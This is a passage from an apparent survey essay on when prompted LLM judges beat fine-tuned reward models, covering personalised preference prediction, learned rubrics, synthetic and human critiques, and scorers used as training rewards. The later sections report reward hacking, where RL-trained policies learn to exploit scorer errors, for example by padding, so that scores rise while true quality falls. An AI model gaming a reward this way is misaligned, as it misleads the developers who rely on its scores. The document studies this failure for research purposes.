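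ELIP is an unusually easy case for small training sets. Telling eight users apart takes three bits of information, and a choice among four answers can supply up to two bits, so two ideal questions could be enough. Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that such simple profiles may miss much of the variety in real preferences.

The prompted models had only 3 to 4 billion weights, so their poor results are weak evidence about large models. They could not even reliably look up an answer in the prompt. When Thonet and colleagues tested them on the training questions, whose answers were in the prompt, Llama got 52.5% right on DnD and 41.9% on ELIP. The researchers attribute this to the format, which asks for an option number instead of ordinary text. Another of their experiments supports that explanation. When the same Llama model wrote its own responses with all the choices in its prompt, an LLM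 judge preferred them to its unpersonalised responses about 70% of the time, so the model had learned something about the user that it couldn't express as an option number.

### Less to estimate

Fitting a few weights works well here because there is less to estimate. In theory, when a model of the right form is fitted by maximum likelihood, estimating d weights from n examples adds about d/(2n) to its average loss. With 20 weights and 50 choices, this is 0.2, compared with a loss of 1.39 from guessing among four answers. With 200 weights, it would be 2.0, and the fitted model could do worse than guessing.

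The approximation fails for a network with 3 billion weights, which can fit 50 choices perfectly in countless ways. On ELIP, the fully fine-tuned Llama model predicted 99.8% of its training choices correctly but only 70.9% of new ones, while FaRM with Phi-4-mini predicted 80.6% of training choices and 75.3% of new ones. The network still does far better than guessing because its earlier training makes sensible solutions more likely. FaRM's lead over it is only 0.1 to 5.5 points, and the smallest of these gaps could easily be due to chance.

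Having few weights also limits what FaRM can learn. If a user cares about something that none of the 20 features measures, more choices won't help. In the crossover formula, FaRM has a smaller *a*, the error that labels can remove, but probably a higher floor *e*. With thousands of choices from one person, the full network would probably overtake it.

Performance then depends largely on the features. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn them from other raters' choices instead of asking a language model for a list. They trained Gemma 2B on about 61,000 comparisons by many artificial raters, giving each rater its own weights on shared features. For a new user, they froze the features and fitted only the weights. Each artificial user liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number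 of adverbs.

With 10 comparisons from a new user, the fitted weights predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained on the same comparisons but without rater identities, did no better than using that model unchanged. Features that describe the average rater evidently don't separate one rater from another. Small neural networks with several layers also did poorly, probably because they had too many weights for 10 examples.

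Barreto and colleagues also derive whom to ask when collecting the comparisons for the shared features. Suppose k labels come from m raters. The gap between training loss and true loss then shrinks roughly as

√(W/k + B/m)

where W is the variation in loss within a rater's choices and B is the variation between raters. More labels from the same people reduce only the first term. With a fixed budget, the best plan is therefore one label each from as many people as possible. This doesn't remove the need to ask the new user, whose weights have to come from their own choices.

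A small trial suggests the approach works on real people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes how 28 volunteers each compared 15 pairs of responses, and the researchers fitted weights over features learned from synthetic data. On 15 further prompts, the volunteers preferred responses tailored with these weights over GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). The ordinary responses weren't personalised, so the trial doesn't show whether putting the 15 choices in GPT-4o's prompt would have worked as well.

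### Reward models that overlook which response won

A reward model can also be trained to take a user's past choices as input, so it doesn't have to be fitted to each user. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that such models use the past responses but largely ignore which one the user preferred.

Their evidence comes from swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on past pairs, keeping only swaps that implied the opposite answer on the new pair. The models changed only 14% of the predictions that had been right. They did make some use of the history, since including it raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. But the same model got only 53% on new pairs, so it had probably learned shortcuts, such as relying on which questions appeared in the history. Explicitly instructing the models to attend to the labels didn't reliably help.

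Their remedy, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), writes the choices into the model's weights. It uses "fast weights", a small part of the network that changes for each user while the rest stays fixed. The model reads the chosen and rejected response of a past pair, and its internal state at the end of each gives two lists of numbers, k⁺ and k⁻. The update to the fast weights W is

W ← W + η·v·(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

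where η is a step size and v is a direction taken from the scoring head, along which scores rise. Because the formula gives the change directly, one forward pass through the network is enough, without the backward pass that ordinary training needs.

In a simplified model with one layer, a new response with internal state k then gains an amount proportional to

Σ (k⁺ − k⁻)·k

summed over the user's past pairs. In other words, it gains points for resembling responses the user chose and loses points for resembling rejected ones. If its similarity is 0.8 to a chosen response and 0.3 to the rejected one, it gains 0.5 units. Swapping the labels turns the gain into an equal loss. In the reversal test, P-TTT changed 78% of its predictions.

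The table shows the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on new pairs, given four past choices per user. MRM, an earlier method, fits a few user-specific weights over shared reward functions.

| Test set | Simulated users | No personalisation | Choices in context | MRM | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 2 types | 49.9 | 53.3 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| UF-P-4 | 4 types | 58.4 | 60.5 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
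| PersonalLLM | 120 users | 48.8 | 51.1 | 58.2 | 61.3 |

P-TTT beats the best rival by up to 5.9 points, and by 3.9 on average over this model and a 1-billion-weight Llama. On UF-P-2 it beats reading the choices in context by 22 points. But that set has only two types of user, those who value helpfulness and those who value honesty, and both appear in training, so the four choices are needed only to identify the user's type. All the models had also trained on thousands of choices by simulated users. Wang and colleagues didn't test a large prompted judge, so their results don't show where the crossover lies.

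### Choices and response times

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, reach a similar conclusion about choices given in context. They prove that the probabilities predicted by a simplified one-layer transformer can stay wrong for some new users, however many of their choices it is given. The model averages the feature differences between the user's chosen and rejected responses, then applies a fixed matrix to predict the next choice. The average is a nonlinear function of the user's true weights on those features, and a fixed matrix can't reverse that relationship for every user.

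They conclude that choices alone are "fundamentally insufficient" for adapting to new people in context. This goes too far, because the proof covers only one simple way of reading the choices. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, ordinary logistic regression recovers the true weights given enough varied choices. Barreto and colleagues use essentially this method for new users.

P-TTT's one-layer formula has the same form as the calculation in the proof, so in theory it has the same flaw. With four choices the flaw hardly matters, because the error from having so little data is probably far larger than the error that would remain with unlimited data.

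Sun and colleagues propose adding response times, since people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the standard model of such decisions, the average choice (coded +1 or −1) divided by the average response time is proportional to the difference in value between the options, and this removes the curve. They tested the idea on data from 42 people choosing between pairs of snack gambles. GPT-2, trained on most of the participants, predicted the choices of the others with these accuracies, in per cent:

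| Input | 4 past choices | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 58.1 | 62.5 | 63.1 |
| Choices and response times | 60.5 | 66.7 | 70.5 |

Even an old, small model can learn something about a real person from choices in its context, at least after training for this purpose. Adding response times seems to help more than doubling the number of choices from 8 to 16. However, the participants had rated all the foods beforehand, and the model used those ratings as features, so it had much more information about each person than 16 choices would provide. Reading times for long chat responses may also be less informative about preference than the time someone takes to pick a snack.

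### Large models given one person's history

Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o the same 10 comparisons they used to fit a user's weights, and both models predicted the user's other choices no better than chance. But the users were artificial, with tastes that no real person has, such as liking adverbs and disliking synonyms. The fitted weights also relied on features learned from 61,000 comparisons by similar users, which the prompted models did not have.

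Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *P-GenRM*, using real people from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, and from PRISM, a set of rated conversations with information about each participant. Their model, P-GenRM, reads a user's history, writes a description of the user and a set of weighted criteria, and scores responses against them. The researchers also gave prompted models the same instructions. Accuracy is in per cent.

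| Scorer | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, plain prompt | 57.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama 70B, past choices added | 58.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 70B, describes the user and sets criteria | 65.6 | 61.6 |
| o3, plain prompt | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| o3, describes the user and sets criteria | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| Llama 8B reward model, fine-tuned on all users together | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| P-GenRM, 8B | 72.7 | 65.3 |

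Giving Llama 70B a user's past choices alone raised its scores by only two or three points. Instructing it to work out what the user wants before judging helped much more. With the same instructions, o3 scored slightly higher than the 8B reward model, which was trained on everyone's choices and couldn't tell users apart. P-GenRM scored 3.5 and 1.5 points higher than o3, but each lead is about one and a half standard errors, so the two may be equally good. P-GenRM also learned its method partly from evaluations that o3 wrote. Averaging 16 of P-GenRM's assessments with another 8 based on similar users raised its scores to 75.9 and 68.1, but o3's assessments weren't averaged this way.

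Zhang and colleagues don't vary the number of labels in this comparison, so it can't show where a crossover lies. Most of fine-tuning's advantage over a plain prompt came from learning what users in general prefer, which raised the 8B model from 56.4% to 67.2% on Chatbot Arena. P-GenRM's personal criteria added another 5.5 points. A team that wants to personalise its scorer may therefore benefit from fitting it to the whole group of users first.

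Model size matters a great deal when the history is a writing sample. In *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models read one text by an author and picked which of two others better matched that author's style. Prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 72% to 79% of the time, Qwen 32B about 87%, and Llama 70B about 94%. A 7B model fine-tuned on 17,200 synthetic examples from other authors only matched the 70B model. The task is easier than predicting choices, since some of the correct answers were an author's own text with a few synonyms swapped. But the results give good reason not to assume that large models fail where 3B models do.

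*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large model can easily apply a person's criteria but has difficulty working them out. It uses 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the list and one that deliberately did not. With only the question and the two answers, the same model picked the right one 72% to 76% of the time, the best result of any scorer. It was right 98% to 99% of the time when it also had the list.

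Adding a user's past posts to the input made general reward models less accurate. When a separately trained model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. Users' histories in the benchmark contain earlier questions rather than choices, and each user has only one test question, so the benchmark can't show a learning curve for an individual.

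The 72% to 76% also overstates how well the models captured personal taste. Ma and colleagues describe the two answers as equally good in general, but their annotators rated the rejected answers about 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chosen ones about 4.9. Simple classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as the frequency of common words, scored 61% to 65%, and some of the fine-tuned reward models did no better.

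Newer judges haven't solved the problem either. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compares scorers with human ratings of personalised responses. Small fine-tuned reward models, including one built on ModernBERT, reached a rank correlation of about 0.3, comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so the highest achievable correlation is probably low. They were also judging on a user's behalf, and the user might have disagreed with them.

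Nobody seems to have published the most useful comparison, which would give a leading model from late 2026 a few dozen choices by one real person and test it against weights fitted to the same choices. ELIP would be an easy place to start. GPT-4o picked each user's answers to fit three simple tastes, so a model that worked out those tastes from 50 choices could apply them in the same way. I expect a strong current model would beat FaRM's 75%. Real people would be a harder test for both approaches because they can't always say what they like.

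## Using the labels to improve the prompt or the training signal

Llama 70B predicted people's choices on Chatbot Arena and PRISM much better when it first turned their past choices into written criteria. Labels from many people can improve a prompt in the same way. Most of the comparisons so far used the labels only for the fine-tuned scorer, so they understate how well a prompted judge can do. Large models can also help fine-tuning by commenting on the training examples, so that a small scorer learns more from each label.

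### A rubric learned from well-written papers

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested judges on sections of computer science papers. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a well-written paper and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the human originals and preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. When the judge scored both versions against a rubric for that section, written using instructions from GPT-5.6, the model's version won every time.

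These rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section had to mention. A model can satisfy such a list by summarizing the whole paper in every section, while a human author leaves most of that material for other sections.

Instead of correcting the rubrics by hand, the researchers optimised the instructions for writing them. Each round had four steps:

1. Following the current instructions, the language model Muse Spark 1.1 reads a paper with one section missing and writes a rubric for that section.
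2. The same model scores the human version and a model's version from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program computes the weighted average and deducts points for the wrong length.
3. Another model, Kimi K2.6, receives the average scores and a list of the training examples, worst first, with the names of the criteria and the judge's brief reasons. It sees neither the papers nor the two versions.
4. Kimi rewrites the instructions to widen the gap between the human and model scores. A limit of about 1,600 words forces it to merge rules instead of piling them up.

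The training set had 32 sections from 8 papers, and the researchers held out 20 sections from 5 other papers. On the held-out sections, the human versions scored 4.2 points below the model's at first and 2.76 points above them after five rounds. The fifth round was the best of seven on these same sections, so the 2.76-point lead is slightly inflated, and five papers is a small sample. The rubrics also worked with a different judge, GPT-5.6, which scored the human versions 1.65 points higher than the model's.

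The method did about as well on stories, where the best held-out lead for human text was 2.77 points, but the lead was only 1.07 points on Wikipedia articles. The method also needs a strong judge. With the same rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B still scored the model's text higher, by 0.80 points on stories and 1.16 on Wikipedia articles.

### Quality or authorship

The label "better" in these pairs is based on who wrote the text, as it was in much of the Writing Quality Benchmark, so a rubric that only detected human writing would score perfectly. Muse Spark picked the 13 papers as the best written of 400, but nobody checked that each original section was better than its replacement.

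The optimised instructions are at least about content rather than punctuation or favourite words. They give 35–40% of the weight to leaving out material that belongs in another section, and they treat omission as a sign of good judgement. This is sensible, but the instructions go too far when they forbid exact numerical results in an introduction and cap the criterion at 5 out of 10 for a single violation. *Aligning Autoresearch* itself quotes a dozen exact scores in its overview of another experiment.

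Li, Jin and colleagues also compared GPT-5.6's sections with human papers of different quality. The human papers led by 1.39 points when well written, 0.95 when average and 0.37 when poor. A rubric that detected only authorship would not obviously produce that gradient. But Muse Spark probably produced the quality ratings too, and even the poor papers outscored GPT-5.6. Either GPT-5.6 writes these sections worse than weak human authors do, or the rubric gives some credit for human authorship.

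The rubric most likely detects a real fault, cramming too much into each section, that models have and good authors mostly avoid. If so, it will stop separating the two once models no longer do this. A better test would be to have experts rank several human sections and check whether the rubric gives the same order. Readers' verdicts on a model trained with these rubrics, covered in the next section, also help, because both texts they compared came from a model.

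Fixed rubrics can become outdated as a model trains. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds new criteria throughout training by comparing pairs of responses. The method improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone.

### Seventy preference pairs

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, started from real preference labels instead of authorship. Their method, Auto-Rubric, changes no weights. For each batch of 10 pairs, it works like this:

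1. A language model reads a request, both responses and the label, and writes criteria that explain why the preferred response is better.
2. A judge applies the criteria to the same pair. If it picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to 10 times.
3. The criteria join a pool, and an embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
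4. A program keeps the criteria that add something new and drops near-duplicates.

When new batches stop adding much, the model sorts the surviving criteria under five headings, and the result goes into the judge's prompt.

The fourth step uses a quantity called the coding rate. If E is the matrix of embeddings and m the number of criteria, then

C = ½ · log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

where I is the identity matrix and ε, a tolerance, is 0.5. Suppose every embedding has length 1. One criterion gives C = 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10, while adding a copy of the first leaves it at 0.80. If the set already holds two unrelated criteria, a copy of either lowers C by 0.03, so the program can tell when to stop. In the experiment it stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria.

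This rule measures how novel a criterion is but not how accurate it is. A criterion that fits only one odd pair is unlike all the others, so the program is likely to keep it. The rule still beat random selection by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2.

The table shows average accuracy on four reward-model benchmarks, in per cent. The hand-written prompt comes from Arena-Hard, a test of chat assistants.

| What the prompt contains | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
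|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 81.8 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Five labelled pairs | 79.3 | 81.5 | 85.2 |
| Hand-written judging prompt | 82.3 | 82.9 | 87.8 |
| Rubric from 70 pairs | 84.6 | 86.3 | 88.9 |

Five labelled pairs made all three judges worse, although five examples had helped GPT-4o on writing quality. The rubric helped all three.

Xie and colleagues point out that Qwen3-8B with the rubric beats the Skywork-V2 reward model built on Qwen3-8B, which averages 82.0% after training on 26 million pairs. They say this took about 370,000 times less data. But Qwen3-8B averaged 81.8% with basic instructions, so it nearly matched the reward model before using any labels. The Llama 3.1 version of Skywork-V2, trained on 40 million pairs, averages 90.9%, more than Claude Sonnet 4 with the rubric. The rubric-guided judge also needs several votes per comparison, which takes more compute than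 a single pass through a reward model.

The rubric may have mostly reminded the judges of criteria they could already apply. When Xie and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from GPT-4, the averages fell by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. A task with unusual conventions, such as one platform's moderation policy, would be a harder test of how much 70 labels can improve a judge through its prompt. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to judges that process images, and uses their verdicts as a training reward.

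### The missing rival

Neither study fine-tuned a scorer on the same 32 or 70 examples, so neither shows where the crossover lies. Li, Jin and colleagues also tried a variant of GEPA, a prompt optimiser whose developers say it can outperform reinforcement learning, but it did no better than their simple loop.

With a few dozen general preference pairs, the rubric would probably beat a new scoring head, which starts from random weights. Fine-tuning a good general reward model on the same pairs would be a stronger alternative. For telling human text from AI text, even a small fine-tuned model might do well with 32 examples, because the difference is easy to spot.

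Prompt optimisation can overfit too. Suppose someone tries seven prompts on 50 labelled pairs, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each measured accuracy is 6.5 points. If the results were independent, the best of the seven would on average be 1.35 standard errors too high, at about 79%. The inflation is smaller when all the prompts are tested on the same pairs, but the reported accuracy should still come from pairs that were not used to choose the prompt.

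### What a synthetic critique was worth in 2024

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) used large models to get more out of each label. They had a model write a short critique of each response separately, without showing it which one the annotator preferred. They then appended the critique to the response and trained a reward model on the combined text with a ranking loss.

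They did this with 5,000 pairs and a 35-billion-parameter base model, then looked up how many plain pairs the same model needed to reach the same RewardBench score.

| Author of the critiques | Plain pairs with the same score | Plain pairs per critiqued pair |
|---|---|---|
| Command R, 35B | about 62,000 | 12 |
| Llama 2 70B | about 62,000 | 12 |
| Command R+, 103B | about 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

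These ratios are rough because they are based on average scores that include RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, where every version of the base model trained on 5,000 pairs did worse than guessing. The plain version scored 25% on those questions, and the version with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques scored 38%.

The benefit of critiques also depended on having few labels and a weak starting model. With Command R+ as the critic, the models with and without critiques performed about equally well at 200,000 pairs. When Ye and colleagues started from a model that had already trained on a lot of preference data, critiques gave no overall gain, and those from most critics made the model worse. Many developers now start from models like that, so the figure of 40 is mainly of historical interest.

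Ye and colleagues also had Command R+ judge the responses directly by scoring each from 0 to 10. It got 6.7% of the reasoning pairs right, while the reward model trained with its critiques got 81%. Command R+ must have given both responses the same score in many pairs, which counted as failures, so the result is little evidence of where the crossover lies.

Rubrics can serve the same purpose as critiques. *C2* (2026) turned 5,000 preference pairs into 14,296 training examples for Qwen3-8B by adding copies of the pairs with a helpful or misleading rubric. The trained model averaged 78.5%, the same as a model trained only on the original pairs but given rubrics from Qwen3-32B at test time.

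### Human critiques on a fifth of the pairs

In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Aligning Autoresearch*) asked how much human critiques help when only some of the pairs have them. Their scorer writes a critique of two responses and then picks one. A guess would be right half the time, so rewarding the scorer only for correct verdicts also reinforces bad reasoning.

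They therefore trained a helper model on the human critiques. It reads the request and both responses and lists one to five points that a good critique should make. A checker then marks each point as covered, missing or wrong. With c points covered, u missing and w wrong, the critique's score is

F1 = 2c / (2c + u + 2w)

A correct verdict earns 1 plus half of the critique's F1 score, and an incorrect one earns nothing. If a critique covers two points, misses one and gets one wrong, its F1 is 4/7, or 0.57, so a correct verdict earns 1.29. When all eight attempts at a pair fail, the scorer gets one more try with the list of missed points, but without the answer.

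Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 preference pairs and included human critiques for 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of them. Accuracy and critique quality improved consistently as the share rose, and 3,000 critiques (5%) were enough for a gain.

At 20%, Qwen3-4B averaged 69.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% when the reward depended only on the verdict. Gemma 3 12B averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.4%. Human critiques don't account for all of these gains, because the run with no critiques still used an untrained helper.

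Most of the benefit came from pairs that had no human critique. When the researchers restricted the extra supervision to the 12,000 critiqued pairs, the averages fell to 67.2% for Qwen and 67.4% for Gemma, leaving Gemma with no gain. Human critiques seem valuable mainly because a model can extract criteria from them and apply those criteria to other pairs, much as Auto-Rubric does with plain labels. Li and colleagues did not include a large prompted judge, so their results show a better learning curve but no crossover.

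### How far the crossover moves

Auto-Rubric removed between 15% and 22% of its judges' errors. In the first section's worked example, a similar reduction, from a 30% error to 25%, moved the crossover from 400 labels to 1,600. Using 70 labels to improve the prompt would then mean that the fine-tuned scorer needs another 1,200 to match it.

Critiques work on the other curve. If each critiqued pair is worth k plain pairs, the scorer's error becomes

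error(n) = e + a·(kn)^(−b)

and the crossover is k times smaller. A value of 4 would cancel the effect of the rubric, and a value of 12, the lowest in the table of critics, would bring 1,600 down to about 130. That is an optimistic use of the number, since Ye and colleagues tested no training set smaller than 5,000 pairs and k shrinks as labels accumulate.

A larger k doesn't change the floor e, so it can't create a crossover where there was none. Critiques could lower the floor if the scorer is also given one for every new text, which may be why 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques beat 200,000 pairs without critiques. But the scorer then needs a large model's output for each text it scores, so it loses most of its cost advantage. The *EnGRICH* scorer avoids that expense because it doesn't need the helper after training, though it must generate its own critique before each verdict.

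## Stories and research plans: scorers used as training rewards

Most of the comparisons so far ranked scorers by how often they agreed with held-out labels. Using a scorer to train a language model is a harder test, because the model's texts change during training and the scorer has to stay accurate on texts unlike those it learned from. The scorer that does better on a fixed test set is often not the better reward. In two of the studies below, fine-tuned scorers did better than prompted judges on labelled examples but worse as training rewards.

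### How training exploits a scorer's mistakes

Most of these studies use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes four or eight responses to each request, and the scorer rates them. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, so over hundreds of steps the policy moves towards whatever the scorer rates highly.

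We can treat a score as true quality plus an error. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, and ρ is the correlation between score and quality, then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

share of a gain in score that is real = ρ²

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Share of the gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.89 | 79% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 65% | 0.45 | 21% |

Suppose a fine-tuned scorer gets 85% on a test set and a prompted judge gets 75%, so the scorer is the better reward at first. If the scorer's accuracy falls to 65% as the policy's texts drift from those the scorer was trained on, and the judge stays at 75%, the judge becomes the better reward partway through training. A crossover measured on the test set would then hold only for the early steps.

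Independent scoring errors waste part of the gain but don't make the texts worse. Quality falls when the scorer rewards something that lowers it, such as padding when the scorer overrates length. Gao and colleagues measured this effect, called reward hacking or over-optimisation, in their 2022 experiments. Picking the best of 20 revisions, as the writing-quality encoder did, is much safer than reinforcement learning because it can only exploit scoring mistakes that already occur among the 20. Reinforcement learning can train the model to produce texts that trigger a rare scoring mistake often.

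### Accurate judges that made poor rewards

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that test accuracy can mislead. Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b in place of human raters and fine-tuned Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of its scores, which run from 0 to 9. Some judges scored immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. They then trained small language models for up to 1,200 steps with each judge's scores as the reward, and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the results.

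Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, times 100.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b first | 85.9 | kept rising |
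| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b first | 89.3 | kept rising |

The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b but had opposite effects. The 14B judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than either of them, but the policies trained with it still ended up with poor grades. Using a larger score-only judge delayed the fall in grades but didn't prevent it. With the 14B judge, Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty for moving too far from the original model, at four strengths, and none of them prevented the fall.

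The score-only judges computed their reward as a probability-weighted average of digits, as the judge of philosophical arguments does. The philosophy judge's low error on held-out critiques is therefore weak evidence that it would stay reliable as a training reward.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report a more direct reversal between fine-tuning and prompting. They needed a scorer to label responses from 30 language models. On RewardBench 2, the fine-tuned Llama version of Skywork-V2 scored 83.9%, while a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights scored 74.4%. But in early experiments, models fine-tuned on Skywork's labels did significantly worse, so the researchers used the prompted judge. They don't report how much worse, so the result is useful only as a warning.

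Reward hacking in the usual sense can't explain that result, because the researchers trained their models with DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The models therefore couldn't find Skywork's mistakes by trying new responses during training. One possible explanation is that picking the best and worst of 30 responses by score selects many of the scorer's largest errors. A benchmark in which the scorer picks the best of four responses tests this less severely.

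Another of their results suggests that a label's accuracy can differ from its usefulness for training even without a scorer. In one dataset, they paired responses from a 32B and a 0.6B Qwen model and always marked the larger model's response as better. DPO on these pairs raised the average over four benchmarks by 13.7 points, more than any other selection method they tried. A reward model trained on the same pairs gained only 10.0 points on RewardBench 2, while one trained on randomly chosen pairs gained 27.8. Much of the DPO gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which a language model grades, and the advantage disappeared with two other training methods.

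### Expert feedback during training

If a scorer becomes less accurate as the policy changes, the obvious remedy is to collect new labels during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks where quality is hard to check. In the first, Qwen3-8B writes stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for AI alignment research and plans the best first experiment. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans, stands in for the human expert. It writes a detailed critique and gives a score from 0 to 100.

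The expert is too expensive to grade every text, so a proxy supplies the reward. The proxy starts as a copy of the model that is learning the task. With fine-tuning, the procedure is:

1. The expert critiques and scores texts from the untrained policy.
2. The proxy learns to reproduce the critiques and scores.
3. The policy trains against the proxy for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert judges new texts from the changed policy, the proxy trains on those judgements, and the policy continues from where it stopped.

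Ye and Benton measure success as the performance gap recovered. If S is the expert's average score for the policy before training, E its score after training directly on the expert's rewards, and M its score after training with the method in question, then

performance gap recovered = (M − S) / (E − S)

Direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so a method that recovers half the gap adds 19.5 points for stories and 9 for plans.

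| Reward for the story writer | Expert judgements | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | about 150,000 | 100% |
| Fixed proxy, prompted | only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Proxy with updated rubrics in its prompt | about 3,000 | up to 35% |
| Proxy with graded examples for each story topic | about 5,000 | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned proxy, smallest version | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | about 80% |
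| Fine-tuned proxy, middle version | 9,000, then 4,500 per update | about 80% |
| Fine-tuned proxy, largest version | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |

The smallest fine-tuned version used about 7,500 judgements. When the scorer is used as a reward for stories, the crossover with the prompted 8B proxy therefore lies below 7,500, even if the prompted proxy gets a rubric. The crossover probably isn't in the low hundreds, because fine-tuning on a small number of critiques at first made the proxy agree with the expert less than prompting alone did, and Ye and Benton recommend starting with thousands. The philosophical judge improved with about 300 ratings, perhaps because it had to learn to produce only a digit instead of a long critique.

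Most of the 3,000 judgements behind the rubrics went to choosing prompts and checking for over-optimisation. Each rubric used 10 graded stories, while choosing among candidate prompts took 800 and each check took another 100. New rubrics hardly helped after the first update.

For research plans, the fixed prompted proxy recovered 39% of the gap, so Haiku was a much better judge than Qwen3-8B from the start. Updating the rubrics recovered about 35%, no better than leaving the prompt unchanged. Fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with about a tenth of the expert judgements that direct training needed. It started with as few as 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 at each update.

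These numbers are encouraging for a developer who can pay for a strong model's judgements, but less so for one who needs human experts. At 10 minutes each, 7,500 critiques would take 1,250 hours. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied noticeably between runs with the same data but different random seeds.

The critiques seem to be essential. When the researchers gave the proxy a scoring head and trained it on the scores alone, using as many judgements as for the largest version, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that judges needed to copy the stronger model's reasoning, so the number of labels at which the crossover occurs depends heavily on what each label contains.

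### Labels from the policy's own texts

Ye and Benton also tested what the fresh judgements add. They took the story proxies from successive updates and trained a new policy from scratch with each one, keeping the proxy fixed. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from the untrained policy, but the second and third recovered the whole gap and the first, which was trained only on those stories, did not.

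The later proxies also had more judgements to learn from in total, so freshness isn't the only difference. But if the larger total had caused the improvement, the later proxies should also have agreed better with the expert on the original stories.

Measuring agreement on the policy's current texts helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. Ye and Benton derive an approximation for one training step:

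change in expert score ≈ η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

where η is a step size. It implies that any positive correlation between the two graders on the same prompts should improve the texts. In practice, the formula mostly predicted gains even while the expert's score was falling. They suspect sudden failures, such as incoherent or overlong stories. Measuring the correlation reliably also takes about 1,000 expert judgements.

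In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues tested the source of the labelled answers, using mathematics problems with known solutions. They had the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, answer difficult problems, used gpt-oss-120b to label 18,774 of its answers as correct or incorrect, and trained Qwen3-32B on them to reason about an answer before judging it. For comparison, they trained the same judge on answers from other models. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions after training with each reward.

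| Reward | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama version, 8B | 36.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on Llama 8B's answers | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the policy's own answers | 43.4 |

All three fine-tuned judges became more accurate on held-out answers like those they had trained on, but only the one trained on the policy's own answers was a better reward than the prompted version. If the labels come from another model's answers, a test set could therefore show a crossover even when the fine-tuned judge is no better than the prompted one as a reward for the policy.

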